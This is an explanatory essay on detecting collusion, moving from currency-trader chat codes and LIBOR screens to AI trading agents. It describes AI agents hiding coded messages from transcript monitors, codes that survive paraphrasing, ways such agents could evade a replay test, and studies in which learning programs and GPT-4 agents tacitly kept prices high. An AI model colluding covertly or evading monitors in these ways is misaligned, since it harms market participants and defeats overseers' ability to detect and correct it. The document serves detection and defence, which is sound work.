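A reviewer can read a whole conversation and miss the collusion in it if the participants use words with a meaning only they know. Most of the language that looks coded in the currency traders' chats was ordinary slang that anyone who worked in the market could have explained.

### Slang, nicknames and a codebook

On the day RBS sold £349 million around the fix, its trader told one chat room "we getting alot betty at fix". The FCA explained in a footnote that "betty" is short for Betty Grable, which rhymes with "cable", traders' name for the sterling-dollar rate. The CFTC also describes "betty" and "cable" as traders' shorthand for the pound. A lexicon that listed only "sterling" and "GBP" would have missed the message, though a colleague at the next desk would have understood it immediately.

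Much of the rest was in plain language. After the fix, people in the chat rooms wrote "bravo", "what a job" and "we fooking killed it right". Fortune's *Free money numptys and mangling the forex scandal in its own words* (2014) printed a selection of the chats for general readers with "a little explanation" of the shorthand and rhyming slang.

The FCA found that traders at RBS and Barclays tried to hide some clients' names by using informal and sometimes derogatory code words when they told outsiders what those clients were doing. The clients were typically central banks, large companies, pension funds or hedge funds, whose orders could move the market. A code word for a client is harder to decode than "betty" because only a small group may know whom it refers to. The FCA did not publish these code words, so it is hard to judge how obscure they were.

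One group went further and agreed on its meanings in advance. *BNP's forex fines in detail* (Hamblin, 2017) describes a New York regulator's case against BNP Paribas, one of whose traders shared a chat room called "We Reign" with seven other yen traders. The group's codebook used letters, punctuation marks and symbols for dozens of clients, and neutral-sounding words for amounts. Members sent it to one another's personal email addresses, and when they revised it in March 2008, they spent a week learning the new version.

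The traders hid the codes inside other words because, as one member of the group put it, the result "will look more like a typo". In October 2008 the BNP trader mentioned a client who had "bought vsmall usdvchf". "Vsmall" stood for a particular amount, and the extra "v" in the name of the currency pair identified the client. The disguise was good because traders' ordinary messages contained similar typos. In the Barclays case, a trader whose orders changed just before the fix wrote "complet fl;ip now". But the BNP trader also reminded the group in plain English to "please keep your lips sealed", which a basic lexicon could have caught.

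Members of a group of traders known as "The Cartel" kept conspiring in code words even after they began to sense that someone was watching, according to Bloomberg's *‘I Owe It All to You’* (2018). They were not very careful even then, and in July 2012 one of them joked that there was "no collusion going on here". Matt Gardiner, who had traded at Barclays and UBS, told a New York jury in 2018 about his chats with the group.

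### How investigators worked out the meanings

Investigators often worked out what a message meant by comparing it with prices and trades. In the Barclays case, a trader at another bank wrote "if we get this 75 bid i will love u both forever". The FCA interpreted 75 as the last two digits of an exchange rate, because the price on the trading platform at the time ended in 57. The fix ended in 77, and a Barclays trader then wrote "we delivered".

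Trading records can also help identify who a nickname refers to. Suppose traders mention "the postman" on 12 days, and a certain pension fund, which trades one day in five, traded on 11 of them. The probability of at least that many matches by chance is about one in five million. An investigator who checked 1,000 words against 200 clients, making 200,000 comparisons, would still expect only 0.04 matches this strong by chance. The method depends on people reusing nicknames, so a group that changed its codebook often would be much harder to decode.

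Trades may show that a phrase prompted trading without settling what the phrase meant. The Star's *HSBC currency unit used code to trigger front running* (2017) reports on the fraud trial of HSBC's former global head of foreign exchange. Prosecutors said he used the phrase "my watch is off" to tip off colleagues about a client's $3.5 billion order, and that the colleagues began buying pounds within about 20 seconds. His lawyer agreed that the phrase was a code, but said it meant colleagues should keep the order from the sales staff. The defence also suggested that the other traders were buying to help fill the client's order. A government expert witness replied that, according to the trading records, they had not sold their pounds to the trader filling it.

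A member of the group can explain code words that are hard to work out from trades. Gardiner told the jury that "a monkey and half a chimp" meant €625,000, with a monkey being €500,000 and half a chimp €125,000. Prosecutors had agreed not to charge him in return for his evidence, which gave the defence a reason to attack his credibility. FX Markets' *Gardiner faces cross-examination* reports his testimony that he would have seen nothing wrong with the chats "apart from the use of code words" until he met the FBI in 2013. The jury acquitted all three of his former chat partners, so understanding the messages was not enough to settle whether the traders had broken the law.

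### How banks keep up with slang

Banks add new terms to their lexicons. The FCA found in 2025 that some banks' lexicons covered emojis and GIFs, and that their systems could also search voice notes and video messages. Lexicons go out of date quickly. ThinkAdvisor's *Emojis Could Prompt a Customer Complaint, FINRA Exec Warns* (2023) cites a lawyer who counted 21 new emojis in a single iPhone update. It also quotes a FINRA official's warning that lexicons built around email may work badly on short text messages full of acronyms. Banks can search for an emoji once it is in the lexicon, but a small group can still agree on its own meaning for that emoji.

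Some firms told FINRA around 2020 that AI tools could decipher tone, slang and code words that a lexicon would miss. FINRA's *AI Applications in the Securities Industry* reports these claims without endorsing them. Modern language models can probably decode "betty", because regulators have publicly explained it, but they are less likely to decode a nickname that six people invented last week.

For other languages, the software company Relativity recommends sending alerts automatically to native speakers, who can recognise slang that a translation would lose. Reviewers also need to know the trading desk. PwC's *FCA highlights shortcomings in market abuse surveillance* summarises the regulator's concern that firms which outsource monitoring may not properly understand how it works. Traders and their managers know the slang best, but they have a conflict of interest. At RBS and Barclays, some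 managers knew of the misconduct or took part in it. A bank could avoid some of this conflict by hiring former traders into compliance, where they would not report to the desk.

Even an expert in the slang may not be able to tell whether a remark is about manipulation. Arroyave's *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14* asks FINRA to require human review of slang-heavy messages, arguing that AI models cannot reliably interpret them. Its example of a phrase that software misreads, "we killed that trade," is nearly the same as the boast after the RBS fix. A former trader would understand both remarks but would still have to look at the trades to know which one was about manipulation.

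### The limit on reading messages

All of these methods rely on clues in the messages, such as an odd word or a recurring nickname. The traders left many clues because they had to remember their codes and were often careless. AI agents may leave fewer because they can follow a new convention as soon as it appears in their instructions.

Suppose a code is so good that every message using it is exactly as likely to come from an honest agent as from a colluding one. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that two agents are colluding, reading their messages gives no reason to change that estimate. A better monitor would not help, because the messages contain no evidence either way. This is why *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* says that agents can, in principle, always fool a monitor that reads only the conversation.

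Denamganaï gives a formula for codes that are less than perfect. Let ε be the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is zero if they are identical. For a monitor that scores messages,

AUROC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2)

When ε is zero, the best possible AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. When ε is 0.0002, the AUROC for a single message is at most 0.51. Over 100 independent messages, the total relative entropy would be 0.02 and the limit would rise to 0.60. Reading more messages can therefore help detect an imperfect code, but not a perfect one, for which ε is zero. Perfect codes are possible with language models if the two parties share a secret key.

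Agents need a shared secret to exchange coded messages, so an operator can also look for signs of it in their private notes. In Denamganaï's simulated market, the agent receiving coded messages mentioned the code in its private notes at all 40 points sampled, so a monitor with access to those notes could have read about it. But an operator can read only its own agents' notes. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that a monitor working across firms may have only messages, tool calls and timing, and that some of those may be missing.

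### Testing who reacts to the wording

Denamganaï's method tests for a code by observing the recipient's behaviour. If a message's wording carries a private code, rewording the message should change what the intended partner does. An uninvolved agent understands only the ordinary meaning, so it should react the same way to both versions. Denamganaï calls this difference between the two agents Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi).

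The test uses logged prompts, so the operator can run it after the event.

1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the other agent's message.
2. Have a language model reword the message while keeping its meaning.
3. Give the original prompt to the partner's model several times, then do the same with the reworded version, and record the action it chooses each time.
4. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.
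5. Compare how much the rewording changed each one's actions.

For a listener L, let p(a) be the probability of action a after the original message and q(a) the probability after the reworded one. Then

PL(L) = average over messages of ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider)

The sum covers all possible actions, which in this market are lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing an asking price. PL is 0 if rewording makes no difference and 1 if it changes the action completely.

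For example, suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but holds it in only one of five replies to the reworded version and lowers it in the other four. The distance between the two sets of replies is 0.8. Because models' replies are partly random, the experimenter also runs the original message a second time. If the partner now holds its price four times and lowers it once, the distance between the two identical tests is 0.2. Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves 0.6. If the outsider's replies do not change at all, PoPLi is 0.6.

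Investigators had to ask Gardiner what his messages meant, and the jury had to decide whether to believe him. Replaying an agent's prompts provides evidence of a private code without anyone's explanation, but it doesn't reveal what the code means.

### Results in five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran ten simulated markets under each of five conditions. In every condition except the first, two sellers shared a bonus based on their combined profit. One of the pair sent scripted remarks, so its messages followed the same statistical pattern whether or not they contained the code. Denamganaï tested 40 messages per condition, or 80 where there was both a code and a stated intention.

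The last two columns give the verdicts of the message-reading monitors, one of which saw only the scripted seller's messages.

| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
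| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | (same markets) | (same markets) |

PoPLi clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. A value of 0.59 means that rewording shifted about 59% of the partner's choices to a different action, beyond any change in the outsider's choices. Neither message monitor clearly separated the two groups. The one that saw all the messages flagged more of the innocent markets than of those with only a code, and it never identified the colluding pair.

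Several checks make the result more convincing. In an earlier version, the outsider did not know the partner's last price, which might have explained the difference between them, but giving it the price changed PoPLi only from 0.62 to 0.59. The outsider also reacted slightly when the seller stated its intention openly, so the low score in that condition was not simply due to the agent ignoring messages. The replays were reasonably faithful, since the partner's original action was the most common reply in 84% of the earlier tests and 92% of the later ones.

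However, the experiment was an easy test of the method. The agents received the code in their instructions, the code depended on a feature that rewording nearly always removed, and a script wrote the messages. The results do not show whether agents would invent such a code themselves, or how well PoPLi would detect one they had invented. Denamganaï also reports averages across ten markets, so a bank could not tell from them how often the test would wrongly flag a single honest pair.

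The full procedure takes 46 model replies for each message tested, or 30 without the check on whether messages affect the outsider's replies at all. Even the shorter version would take 30 million replies to test a million messages. The procedure is therefore better suited to investigating a pair of agents already under suspicion for other reasons.

### Codes the test would miss

PoPLi cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning. If two agents have agreed that any remark about the weather is a signal, a paraphrased remark about the weather is still a signal. The partner will react to both versions in the same way, so the score would be zero even with a perfect paraphraser.

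Agents that expected the test could also evade it. The method replaces only the latest message, so it may miss a convention spread over several earlier ones. And because the outsider is a copy of the partner's model, it may already be able to interpret any convention that the model learned in training. Denamganaï suggests trying a different supplier's model as the outsider, which would matter for banks whose agents all run on the same model. The method cannot detect collusion that needs no messages, as the second row of the table illustrates.

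A high PoPLi score does not prove collusion either. Two honest agents might share an abbreviation that the paraphraser rewords incorrectly. The rewording would then change what the message means to the partner but not to the outsider, and the score would rise.

The monitor in *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) also estimates influence on agents' actions, and combines this estimate with signs of unusual activity inside the models. In a simulated auction, it had an AUROC of 0.993 when all the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. These figures pool collusion in text with collusion through a fixed code in the models' internal states, so they do not show how well the monitor detects either kind alone.

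### Rewording every message

An operator can also use rewording as a defence, by having a model paraphrase every message before the recipient sees it. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning but removes any code carried by the exact words. Unlike PoPLi, this requires no prior suspicion, and it works even if nobody discovers the code.

Paraphrasing limits codes more reliably than it eliminates them. Denamganaï cites experiments in which paraphrasing restricted researchers' codes to about three bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words). Three bits can distinguish eight options, and two sellers deciding whether to hold or lower their prices need only one. In other experiments, researchers optimised one-bit codes to survive paraphrasing, and these still got through more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

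Codes carried by meaning also survive paraphrasing. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, found this with summaries of people's finances and employment that a model used to accept or reject each person. A more aggressive paraphraser also damaged summaries that contained no code. It made the language vaguer and dropped details such as high expenses and negative cash flow, which biased the model towards acceptance.

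The same loss of detail could be expensive on a trading desk. A paraphraser might turn "The client will sell £200 million at four unless the rate falls below 1.62" into "the client plans to sell a large amount of sterling this afternoon". An operator could reduce this risk by putting amounts, prices and times in separate fields and paraphrasing only the comments. Those fields could still carry hidden information, so software would need to check them against the actual order.

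Paraphrasing also adds a model call to every message. The operator should log both the original message and the paraphrase, because an investigator would need the original wording to test for a code.

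## Comparing messages with trades and outcomes

If colluders use a good enough code, a reviewer will find nothing suspicious in the wording of their messages. But to profit from colluding, they still have to do something, such as sell more than their clients asked for or refuse to cut a price, and those actions leave separate records.

Messages and trades can each mislead when read alone. Traders brag and guess, so someone who boasts about moving the fix may have traded too little to affect it. A suspiciously large sale just before four o'clock may come from a bank that has to sell at about that time to fill large client orders. Reviewers can avoid many of these mistakes by comparing the messages with the trades.

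### Joining a message to a trade

Suppose a bank's clients want to sell £120 million at the fix. A trader at a rival bank tells the bank's trader in a chat room that the rival is selling too. The bank then agrees to buy another £80 million from other dealers at the fix rate and sells £200 million in the market at an average of $1.2510. The fix comes out at $1.2502.

The reviewer must first determine whether the message came before the trading. If the archive stamps the message 3:42:10 and the trading platform stamps the first sale 3:41:30, the message seems to have come too late to influence that sale. But if the archive's clock runs a minute fast, the trader received the message at 3:41:10, twenty seconds before selling. A reviewer should check the clocks against each other before relying on gaps of less than a few minutes.

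The next step is to compare the amount sold with what the clients needed. The bank sold £80 million more than the £120 million its clients needed. The excess may have an innocent explanation, such as a client order that arrived by phone and never reached the order system, or a position that another desk passed on. Netting off client orders would also reduce the amount left to sell. If the trader had already matched £50 million of them with a buyer at another bank, only £70 million would have remained.

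Then the reviewer works out who gained. The bank sold £200 million for $0.0008 per pound more than it paid at the fix, making a profit of $160,000, of which $64,000 came from the extra £80 million. The clients' loss is harder to calculate because nobody knows where the fix would have been without the extra selling.

The gain may also appear in a different part of the bank. The FCA noted that Barclays' currency options staff had the opportunity to try to move the fix or the market rate to benefit their own positions. Some options pay out only if a currency touches a certain rate, so a tiny movement can determine whether the bank owes a client millions or nothing. A bank that stood to pay $2 million if the euro reached $1.30 could lose $200,000 holding the rate down and still save a net $1.8 million. A reviewer who looked only at the spot trades, the ordinary purchases and sales of currency,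 would see only the $200,000 loss.

One suspicious day proves little, so the reviewer also needs days for comparison. Perhaps the trader sold much more than clients needed on nine of the 12 days with a chat about the fix, but on only 15 of 100 days without one. Order size might explain the difference, because traders probably chat more when they have large orders, and large orders may also be harder to match exactly. The fair comparison is with days when the orders were about as large and nobody discussed them.

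### Screens that use only prices

People outside a bank cannot see its messages or client orders, so economists have looked for signs of collusion in published prices. They use calculations called screens to pick out firms or periods that deserve investigation because their prices don't look like the result of competition.

One of the best-known screens looks for unusually steady prices. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues studied suppliers that had rigged bids to sell frozen fish to the US military (*A Variance Screen for Collusion*, 2006). After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices varied, rose by more than 200%. Colluding firms may change prices less often because every change risks an argument among them.

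Rosa Abrantes-Metz and other economists applied several screens to LIBOR. Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues circulated the first study in August 2008, nearly four years before the Barclays fine, and published it as *Libor manipulation?* (2012). They compared one-month dollar LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates. They also compared individual banks' submissions with the banks' market values and the cost of insuring against their default, since a riskier bank should have to pay more to borrow. They found some individual submissions odd but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with material manipulation of the rate.

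That conclusion now seems too reassuring, but the study and the later evidence can both be right. On 29 November 2007, within the months the study covered, Barclays lowered its one-month dollar submission by 0.2 percentage points, which could change the published average by at most 0.025 points. The derivatives traders usually wanted even smaller changes. LIBOR moved by much more than that during the crisis for ordinary reasons, so a test of the published rate was unlikely to detect such small changes.

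In *Tracking the Libor rate*, Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge (2011) tested whether the second digits of LIBOR followed Benford's law. Under this law, which many naturally occurring sets of numbers follow, lower second digits are slightly more common than higher ones: 0 appears about 12% of the time and 9 about 8.5%. They found two periods between 2005 and 2008 when LIBOR departed significantly from this pattern.

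Benford's law works best for numbers that range widely, though, and LIBOR sometimes hardly moved. The US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate at 5.25% from June 2006 until September 2007, and one-month dollar LIBOR stayed close to 5.3% for most of that time. Its second digit was nearly always 3, so the rate would fail the test even if every bank was honest.

The same quiet year makes the steadiness screen harder to interpret. Abrantes-Metz and Metz reported in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (2012) that the banks' one-month dollar submissions were almost identical until August 2007, when they suddenly spread out. This pattern fits banks that had agreed on a number, but it also fits banks that all expected the Federal Reserve to leave interest rates unchanged and saw little difference in one another's risk until the credit crisis began that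 month.

Snider and Youle (2010), in *Does the LIBOR reflect banks' borrowing costs?*, based their test on the rule for calculating LIBOR. Because the average left out the four lowest submissions, a bank that wanted a low LIBOR had a reason to lower its submission to about the edge of that group but no further. Submissions from banks with this motive should therefore cluster around the edge, and Snider and Youle found that they did. This is better evidence than a rate that looks too low, because honestly reported borrowing costs would not be expected to cluster there. But banks that lowballed because they were afraid of looking weak could also have submitted rates near the edge, without any agreement.

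For currencies, the usual sign of rigging is a sudden price move before the 4 p.m. London fix, followed by a quick reversal. Bloomberg's *Currency Spikes at 4 P.M. in London Provide Rigging Clues* (2013) examined 14 currency pairs over two years and found this pattern on 31% of the last trading days of the month. For the most heavily traded pairs, such as the euro and the dollar, the figure was about half.

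*Forex Trading and the WMR Fix* (Evans, 2018) analyzes ten years of prices for 21 currency pairs. Rates were extraordinarily volatile just before and after the fix and tended to reverse direction afterwards, especially at the end of the month. Evans found these patterns inconsistent with standard models of competitive currency trading.

Pension funds and asset managers adjust their currency holdings at the end of the month, and many want to trade at the fix rate. If most of them need to sell pounds, the price may fall while banks handle the orders and recover afterwards. The pattern appeared in every currency pair throughout the decade, which suggests a market-wide cause more than the work of a few chat groups. Those groups may have made some jumps larger, but we cannot tell which ones from prices alone.

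These screens were cheap and used public data, and their results could have justified asking for the banks' records. A bank could run a much better screen itself because it knows whether its traders would gain from a higher or lower rate. For example, it could test whether its submissions were lower on days when its derivatives desk needed a low rate, which outsiders could not do.

### How trade surveillance fails

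Neither Barclays nor RBS had designed its trade monitoring to catch collusion. The FCA said its handbook had no detailed requirements for systems and controls in currency trading. But industry codes had recognised the importance of such controls since 1975, and the codes in force during the scandal described manipulative practices as unacceptable.

A typical trade alert is triggered when a measure of one trader's activity in one product, such as their share of trading just before a benchmark is set, exceeds a threshold. In collusion, the suspicious activity may be spread over several banks, each below its own threshold, or over several products, as when one desk moves a rate and another holds the option that benefits. In the 1LoD survey, 82% of firms described their surveillance for abuse across products as "Developing" or "Basic", and only 37% were satisfied with their trade surveillance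 technology.

Monitoring can also fail because the system never receives the data. In March 2024 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million. The Comptroller's office found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues around the world. In May the CFTC fined the bank another $200 million but credited $100 million of the earlier fines towards it.

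The CFTC's case concerned billions of order messages on one US exchange between 2014 and 2021. Nearly all came from algorithmic trading firms that traded through JPMorgan. The bank had assumed the exchange's data feed was reliable and had not checked that it was complete. JPMorgan itself found that data was missing, and it said it had identified no employee misconduct or harm to clients. That finding is only partly reassuring, because it depends on searches the bank made years after some of the trading. A surveillance team could catch this kind of failure earlier by comparing the number of orders in its system with the number the exchange billed for.

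In the 1LoD survey, 48% of firms had not linked any of their surveillance controls. At these firms, an alert about a chat and an alert about a trade may go to different teams, and each team may close its alert for lack of evidence. AI may help, but 1LoD reports that early AI agents for surveillance have worked better on conversations than on trading data.

Regulators have started to lose patience with gaps that firms know about. In a foreword to the survey, Richard Littlechild of the FCA accepted that abuse across products and venues is hard to monitor but wrote that "doing nothing is not an option".

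### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to compare with the trades. It can arise when a seller expects a rival to match every price cut and so decides not to cut. Economists have long known that this can happen between people, but it takes patience and a fairly accurate guess about how the rival will respond. The question for AI is whether programs can find such strategies by themselves.

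*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known early answer. Two simulated sellers repeatedly chose from a list of 15 prices. Each used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the profit each one brings in each situation. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

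The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive sellers would earn 100, a monopolist would earn 200 and the programs earn 185, then Δ is 0.85. In the experiments, Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9.

High profits might have meant only that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The first seller lost more from its rival's response than it had gained from the cut. Economists expect this pattern from collusion, though neither program had any concept of an agreement.

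The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that never changed. Few real firms could afford to experiment with bad prices for so long. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, also argued that such results can come from too little exploration. A program that stops trying lower prices too early may never discover that they would be profitable.

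*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with just two stations, profit margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted the software. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, a single adopter should have gained too. The researchers had to infer adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

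### Language models as sellers

The objection about long training is weaker for language models because they have already learned something about pricing before they enter a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds. It also wrote notes to itself, which the program included in its next prompt, but it could not send messages to the other agent.

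The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise its long-run profit. The first stressed that it should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the second reminded it that a lower price usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets but were substantially higher under the first. The agents' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war, and further tests indicated that this concern contributed to the high prices.

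A manager could raise prices across a market with an instruction that sounds like ordinary business advice. A reviewer of communications would find no messages, and the instructions would not mention the rival's cooperation. The private notes would be more useful, but a note about avoiding a price war would not prove collusion, since competitive firms worry about price wars too.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be more or less prone to keeping prices high. The simulated market also made high prices easier to sustain, because it had only two sellers and stable conditions. More sellers would usually make this harder, because each would gain more by undercutting the rest. The speed is notable, since 300 rounds of daily pricing would take less than a year.

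### AI traders that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) probably describes the Wharton simulation that the Chinese press reported on. It studies a market in which several speculators know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on that information, the price moves quickly to the right level and little profit remains. They earn more, at the expense of less informed investors, if they all trade cautiously, because the price then stays wrong for longer.

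The speculators were learning programs that could not communicate, and they ended up trading cautiously. The researchers identified two separate causes.

In calm markets where prices revealed relatively little information, the programs learned a form of punishment. If the price moved more than cautious trading could explain, they began trading heavily, as though another program had stopped cooperating. This resembles the retaliation in Calvano's experiments.

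In noisier markets, the programs learned badly. Heavy trading sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck, and a program that suffers such a loss may abandon the strategy for good. Because the programs all learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and they all benefit. The researchers call the first cause artificial intelligence and the second "artificial stupidity".

An investigator could copy Calvano's test by making one trader deviate and watching how the others respond. The test should find the punishment in the first case but not in the second, where there would be none, even though outside investors would still lose money.

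Newer work by the same group covers deliberate planning. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Dou and Goldstein in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. In principle, the speculators could buy first, wait for the rising price to attract these investors, and sell to them at the top. Each speculator would need the others not to sell too early. The resulting price pattern could look like an ordinary bubble.

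All these experiments leave out much of what happens in a bank. Banks use different software, new competitors enter, and managers limit what a program can trade. Few banks let AI agents trade alone. However, language-model agents no longer need a long and expensive period of trial and error before deployment. The experiments are good evidence that agents can reach high prices without communicating, but they don't show how common such prices would be in real markets.

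### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has become more specific about these risks over the past two years. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, gave a speech on trading algorithms in May 2024 called *Monsters in the deep?*. According to the law firm Ashurst, he warned that an algorithm might learn that unstable markets are profitable and then make shocks worse. His proposed remedies included testing algorithms together in simulated markets, limiting their risks and losses, and having managers watch for erratic behaviour.

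In April 2025 the committee raised the concern that models could "facilitate collusion or other forms of market manipulation" without their human managers intending it or knowing about it, according to a report carried by News Sniffer, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. That October, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

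Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech at a quantitative finance workshop, published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. The title refers to an old problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of traders to buy and sell when others need to.

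Most of the Bank's other warnings this year have been about herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on herding. In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment, which examined herding and the effects of agents interacting across institutions.

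Herding and collusion can produce the same trades for different reasons. A herding agent sells because of the news, and would sell even if it expected no response from the others. A colluding agent sells or holds back because of how it expects the others to respond. Regulators worried about a crash may not need to distinguish the two, since the selling does the same damage, but someone looking for misconduct does.

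### Why agents' outcomes are harder to read

Human investors already crowd into the same trades. *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) explains that quantitative investors tend to reach similar answers because they apply similar mathematics to the same data. When something goes wrong, they all try to sell at once and lose more than they expected.

Copies of one AI model have even more in common. Two independent traders who each sell before the fix on half of all days will both sell on about a quarter of them. Two copies of a model that read the same news might both sell on nearly half of all days. A screen that assumed they were independent would flag them every month, although neither copy's trades depended on the other's. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) uses a simulated stock market to show how similar prompts can also produce correlated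 trading.

An operator can partly separate the two explanations by rerunning the agents, as in the replay tests for private codes. One test gives a fresh copy of one agent the same public information, without the other agent's messages or any shared notes. If the copy makes the same trade, the agents may have matched without communicating. Another test changes the rival's past prices in the prompt. If the agent keeps its price at $95 only while the rival does, and drops to $80 for several rounds after the rival undercuts it, it is at least responding to the rival as a colluder would. Ordinary competitors match price cuts too, so the operator should check whether the agent cuts its price further, or for longer, than matching would require.

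Two identical agents may also reach a high price because each expects a copy of itself to make the same choice. Both may then pick $95 in the first round, before there is any history to alter. Replacing one agent with a different model would test for this better than altering the history would.

The lack of a record of normal behaviour is harder to fix. The LIBOR studies could compare the rate with other borrowing costs, and Evans had a decade of currency prices. A company that assigns agents to a new task, such as bidding against each other for computer time, may have no earlier period of competition to compare them with. An experimenter can calculate the competitive price in a laboratory market because they know every seller's costs, but a real operator rarely knows its rivals' costs. Even a good record of the agents' behaviour may become useless when the supplier updates the model.

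Operators could create a baseline before deployment, using the kind of simulated market that Hall recommended in 2024. They could run the agents with no shared channel, then with different models as rivals, and record how prices and profits vary. This would be quicker than waiting years for real data. However, the agents may already collude tacitly in the test, and the operator would then record high prices as normal. Including simple programmed sellers that always undercut a high price would help to reveal this.

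Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, is more pessimistic. He argues that people cannot translate an AI agent's decision rule into their own concepts, so they cannot verify its goals from outside. An agent with the wrong goals could then go undetected, and market prices would become harder to interpret. This argument is theoretical, and it probably overstates the difficulty of the narrower task of detecting collusion. A replay can show what changes an agent's behaviour even if nobody understands how it decides, although it covers only the situations someone thought to try.

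Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets so that some keep a human fallback. He proposes this for another reason, but it might also help with the missing baseline. Prices in those markets would give investigators a baseline for the prices that AI agents set, provided the human traders were not colluding as well.

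## Deciding whether a flagged exchange is collusion

A reviewer who has suspicious messages and matching trades still has to judge whether they amount to collusion. In the benchmark scandals, regulators and criminal courts often reached different results from similar messages, largely because they had to answer different questions.

### Findings against banks

The FCA fined Barclays in 2015 for failing to take reasonable care to control its currency business, and treated the traders' attempts to rig the fix as behaviour those failings had allowed. The FCA therefore had to show that the controls were inadequate, but not that any particular trader had committed a crime. Barclays also settled early, which cut the fine by 20% from £355.5 million and spared the regulator a contested hearing.

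The FCA accepted that netting off is not always improper. Dealers had discussed the practice with a Bank of England official present, but the FCA concluded that these discussions did not affect the banks' liability, because each bank was responsible for controlling the risks. The discussions could matter much more to a trader accused of a crime, since they might suggest that he honestly thought the practice was allowed.

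Six banks pleaded guilty to related charges in the United States. The National's *London forex traders found not guilty in US rigging case* puts their combined fines at more than $2.8 billion. Four of the six had employed the traders who went on trial in New York in October 2018, but the pleas did not establish whether those men were guilty.

### The acquittals in New York

Chris Ashton of Barclays, Rohan Ramchandani of Citigroup and Richard Usher, who had worked at RBS and JPMorgan, belonged to the chat group known as "The Cartel". Prosecutors charged them under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, with conspiring to fix prices and rig bids in the euro-dollar market. According to the US Department of Justice, the indictment covered December 2007 to January 2013 and alleged that the men coordinated their trading around the fixes. They faced up to ten years in prison, but the jury acquitted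 all three.

Juries do not publish their reasons, but a juror quoted in FX Week's *FX Cartel traders found not guilty* said "we didn’t think the prosecution had enough evidence". Two of Usher's lawyers, Feldman and Gidley (2019), give a fuller but partisan account of the defence in *What Headlines Missed About ‘Cartel’ Traders’ Trial 1 Year Ago*.

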